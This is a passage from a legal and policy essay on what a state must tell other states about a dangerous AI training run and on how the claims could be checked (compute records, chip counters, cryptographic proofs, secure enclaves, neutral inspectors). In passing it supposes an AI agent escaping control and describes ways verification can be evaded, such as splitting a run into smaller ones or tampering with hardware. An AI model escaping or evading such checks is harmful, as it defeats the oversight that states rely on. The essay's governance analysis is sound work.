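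The results of dangerous-capability tests are the most important and most disputed item. Before the run there is no model to test, so the first notice has to rely on forecasts and on results from the developer's earlier models. Because the duty to inform extends to later data, the government would have to send an update once it had results.

A state could not entirely withhold the results of dangerous-capability tests, because any description of the risk and the possible harm depends on them. It could remove the test questions, the prompts and the exact scores. Pistillo and Stix sort early signs of each dangerous capability into zones, with stricter protection for the information as a model gets closer to an agreed limit. Using such zones, a government could report, for example, that the model had moved from the second zone to the third for cyberattacks. This would show other states the direction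 and speed of the change while revealing little to competitors about how to repeat it.

A state has a stronger case for withholding some results than others. If the model can break into a rival's military command system, warning the rival would let it repair the system, and the state of origin would lose a military advantage. The state could honestly call that result vital to its security. It could hardly say the same of a flaw the model finds in hospital software that both countries use, because the flaw endangers its own patients too.

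A state can report the results of safeguard tests without the method. "The filters blocked 97 percent of test requests about nerve agents" shows other states how much protection to expect without showing attackers which requests got through. Security measures are harder to describe, because admitting that the company could not stop a foreign intelligence service would invite one to try. The government may reasonably withhold such a finding until the company has fixed the weakness, but it should state which security standard applies and promise to report any theft of the model's weights.

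A state has the least excuse for withholding information about incidents because, according to the Commission, the exception does not cover emergencies. The state must report an emergency "without delay", which means immediately on learning of it. If an agent escaped or someone stole the weights, the state would have to tell other states what had happened and how to protect themselves. It could leave out how the escape worked, but not facts that were merely embarrassing, because embarrassment is not a protected interest under Article 14.

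The commentary also does not extend the exception to Article 16, which requires contingency plans for emergencies. The Commission expected such plans to include early warning systems and national points of contact. Foreign intelligence services may well be interested in the officials who staff these contact points, but the government can give an office's phone number instead of their names.

### The argument that the exceptions leave nothing

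A sceptic could call this example naive and argue that a state can lawfully refuse every request, which would make the duty worthless. The sceptic's reasons would be that almost everything about an AI model concerns intellectual property, that the state of origin judges its own claims, that describing a dangerous capability can help to spread it, that the recipients would include rivals, and that the government may not even hold the developer's data. Each of these premises needs a separate answer.

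#### Almost everything concerns intellectual property

Read literally, Article 14 lets a state withhold even an evaluation report, because the report is under copyright. The commentary suggests a narrower reading, under which the state could withhold the report but not the fact that a model passed a test.

The article attaches the duty to cooperate to all three grounds for withholding information: national security, industrial secrecy and intellectual property. The Commission, however, described the duty as applying to a state that withholds information "on the grounds of security or industrial secrecy", and did not mention intellectual property. A government could therefore argue that it would owe nothing more if it relied on intellectual property alone, but the article's text contradicts this. A state could keep most of its documents, but it would still have to describe the risk.

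#### The state judges its own claim

Article 14 is not a self-judging clause, so a state has no legal right to decide alone what to withhold. In practice it mostly could, because the training run in the example would probably be over before a fact-finding commission reported.

The government could not withhold everything on its own judgment. The ally and the rival could check whether the notice estimated the probability of harm and named the kinds of system at risk, but not whether the estimate was honest. No wording of the exception can change that.

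#### Describing a dangerous capability can spread it

Some descriptions of a risk can help others cause harm. The steps a model took to make a toxin are instructions for making it, and the location of an unknown flaw in common software shows attackers where to look. Even just knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem within a single country. It proposes that a government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had carried out the required reviews and state the targets and foreseeable side effects, but leave out the classified evidence. A notice about an AI model could likewise describe its effects without disclosing the methods behind it.

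Malik and colleagues concede that officials could satisfy a purely written requirement with empty statements. They would therefore let the committee question the technical reviewers in a closed session, since a false account is harder to keep up under questioning than to write. They know of no direct test of this idea. Questioning would also be harder to use between states, because a foreign official who questions a developer's engineers may learn more than the developer's government intended. A neutral expert could ask the questions instead.

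The premise still holds for recipes, and for software flaws until the maker has repaired them. It doesn't justify withholding information about which kinds of harm a model makes more likely.

#### The recipients would include rivals

The most serious difference between AI and the activities the Commission had in mind, such as running a chemical plant near a border, is that an AI model on a network could harm almost any country. The Articles apply whether or not two states share a border, so a government that hosts a dangerous model might have to notify its main adversary.

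A state doesn't have to tell every other state the same things, because how much it may withhold depends on its reason for withholding. Information that would help a rival plan an attack may be harmless to share with an ally, so the rival would get only the minimum and the ally would get much more.

The Commission also suggested that states could exchange information through an international organisation when many of them may need it. The organisation could hold the detailed results and send each state only the warnings that concerned it. A government would then have to trust the organisation rather than its rival, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention trust the OPCW.

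Many governments would also refuse this. Malik and colleagues compared the oversight committees of six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice they propose, because the laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude current operations. A state that won't describe its cyber weapons to its own legislators is very unlikely to describe them to a rival. This reasoning applies almost fully to military capabilities, but for a commercial model that endangers hospitals and power grids everywhere, it justifies a shorter notice, not a refusal.

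#### The state may not hold the developer's data

A government cannot pass on information it never received. But in the example, it could not lawfully let the run begin without a risk assessment, so it would have at least that assessment to send.

Most countries have no such licensing law for AI, but inadequate domestic law has failed as an excuse before. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, over warships built in Britain for the Confederate side in the American Civil War, the tribunal criticised the British government for overlooking its obligation to change its laws when they were insufficient. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for not having regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The Commission cited both cases to explain the diligence it expected of states. A government could therefore be in breach because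 it chose not to ask its AI companies about serious risks.

Even if a state breaches its duty to inform by withholding data, other states still lack the data. Reports required by law may also be wrong. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical means of checking them.

#### What survives

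Even if the sceptic were right about all five premises, the state of origin would still owe a general description of the risk. The sceptic's strongest points are that nobody can make the state prove its claims and that a rival will often receive only a summary. The rival has little reason to believe that summary. If the state says its model cannot help make biological weapons, the rival's officials will wonder whether the tests were real and may plan for the worst. A short notice would be much more useful if the state of origin could prove it was true.

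### How to prove a fact without revealing the secret

Several methods could let a developer prove one fact about a model while hiding the rest. Article 14 requires a state to give as much information as possible, so these methods affect what it may withhold. Once a developer can prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the run's size, a state can no longer refuse on the ground that proof would expose a secret.

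Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. The table shows those most relevant to a notice about a training run.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing and usage records; rough power monitoring; inspections of data centres |
| Near term, after more engineering | Locating chips by how long their signals take to travel; registers of advanced chips |
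| Needs research and development | Counters built into chips; proof of how a company trained a model; secure enclaves reliable enough for a regulator |
| Speculative | Runs that start only after several governments approve them with cryptographic keys |

#### Compute records checked by hardware

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from the pattern of power and network use. Ansari cites a test in which it did so with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody was trying to deceive it. An inspector could compare a company's declared compute with billing records without seeing its code. The method fails if the company uses computers that the inspector doesn't know about or divides the work among several providers. Ansari also cites a calculation that the developers of the BLOOM language model could in theory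 have disguised its training as 58 smaller runs.

Counters inside the chips would be harder to evade. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that better counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

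Another proposal, FlexHEG, adds a separate processor in a sealed case next to each AI chip to monitor what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how a government could use it to show that a run met agreed limits and that the model passed agreed tests, without revealing the run's exact size or the model's scores. In the invented example, the rival would learn that the run used fewer than 10^28 operations, but not the exact number. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure.

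A device outside the chips might be easier to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that both sides could later check it against what the operator had declared. The design is only an outline, and it doesn't cover computers that the operator never declared.

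All such hardware is open to physical tampering, because the state under inspection owns the building. Ansari argues that no chip can resist a government with a specialised laboratory, but that it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle. He considers it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a weakness that someone builds into every chip at the factory.

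#### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer computes a short code from the model's weights and hands it over. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but if the developer later substituted other weights, they wouldn't match it. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

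*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a proof for the training of language models. The auditor learns one value but not the weights, the training data or the model's internal calculations. The auditor repeatedly sends random challenges, which a developer with false figures would be very unlikely to answer correctly.

Without a safeguard, the codes in this design could also easily leak information about the weights. The weights are rounded, so a row of them has relatively few possible values. An auditor who guessed a row's contents could compute the code for that guess and check whether it matched. The design prevents this by mixing a random number into each code.

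Older methods are simpler but reveal more. In "proof of learning", the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker then repeats a few training stages to see whether they produce the next saved copy. The checker needs access to the weights and data, so one proposal is to run the check on a small computer cluster that both sides trust.

Some tools are at a much earlier stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs a record of the model, data and settings used in training, so an outsider can detect any later change. The prototype handles training for classification and regression on tables and images, which is far simpler than training a frontier model.

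A commitment proves something only about the model it covers, so it can't show that the company isn't training another one elsewhere. It would help most with the part of the notice that describes a declared model, such as a claim about the model's score on an agreed test.

#### Tests inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor where the computer's owner can't see the code or data. The processor signs a statement of which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in an enclave, with the developer supplying the model and the auditor supplying the test. Neither sees the other's secrets, and the auditor receives a signed result.

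A rival state could bring its own questions about pathogens or cyberattacks, and the state of origin wouldn't have to reveal the model's weights. This is close to ideal for a government that fears its test methods will help competitors. But the rival would have to approve the exact form of the result, because detailed answers could be dangerous, and the state of origin would want to check that the questions weren't designed to extract the model's secrets.

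The method depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. A European regulator might trust an American company's chips, but China probably would not if the American government were making the claim. Enclaves also have a poor security record, and researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version. Ansari adds that the enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once, so they were better suited to small tests than to supervising a whole training run.

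#### Neutral evaluators

A person can read the secret material and report a conclusion without any new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with AI rules. Three depend on devices in or around the chips, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. According to the paper, governments could prepare the methods based on people fairly quickly, but someone could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made much more progress.

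A whistleblower programme fails if everyone involved in a violation stays silent out of loyalty, and an interviewer may not notice a lie. Ansari reports that experts see no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres, but that they consider the most demanding audits not yet feasible. These audits combine surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception.

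The rival in the example would reject an evaluator that depended on the developer for future contracts, and the state of origin would reject one with ties to the rival's army. The rules for chemical weapons inspections solve a similar problem by excluding nationals of either government. An evaluator chosen this way could run the tests under managed access and report a zone or a range. The developer would have to give up control over the wording of the conclusion, which the main American companies were reluctant to do in 2026.

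Even perfect proof that a model scored below an agreed limit would not show that the limit was safe, as Baker and colleagues point out. The other states would still need their own experts to judge whether the test measured the right thing.

With the methods available in 2026, the government in the example could let inspectors compare its compute range with billing records and power use, and let a neutral evaluator confirm the test results. That would probably satisfy the ally. But the government could not yet prove to the rival that no undeclared run was under way in another building.
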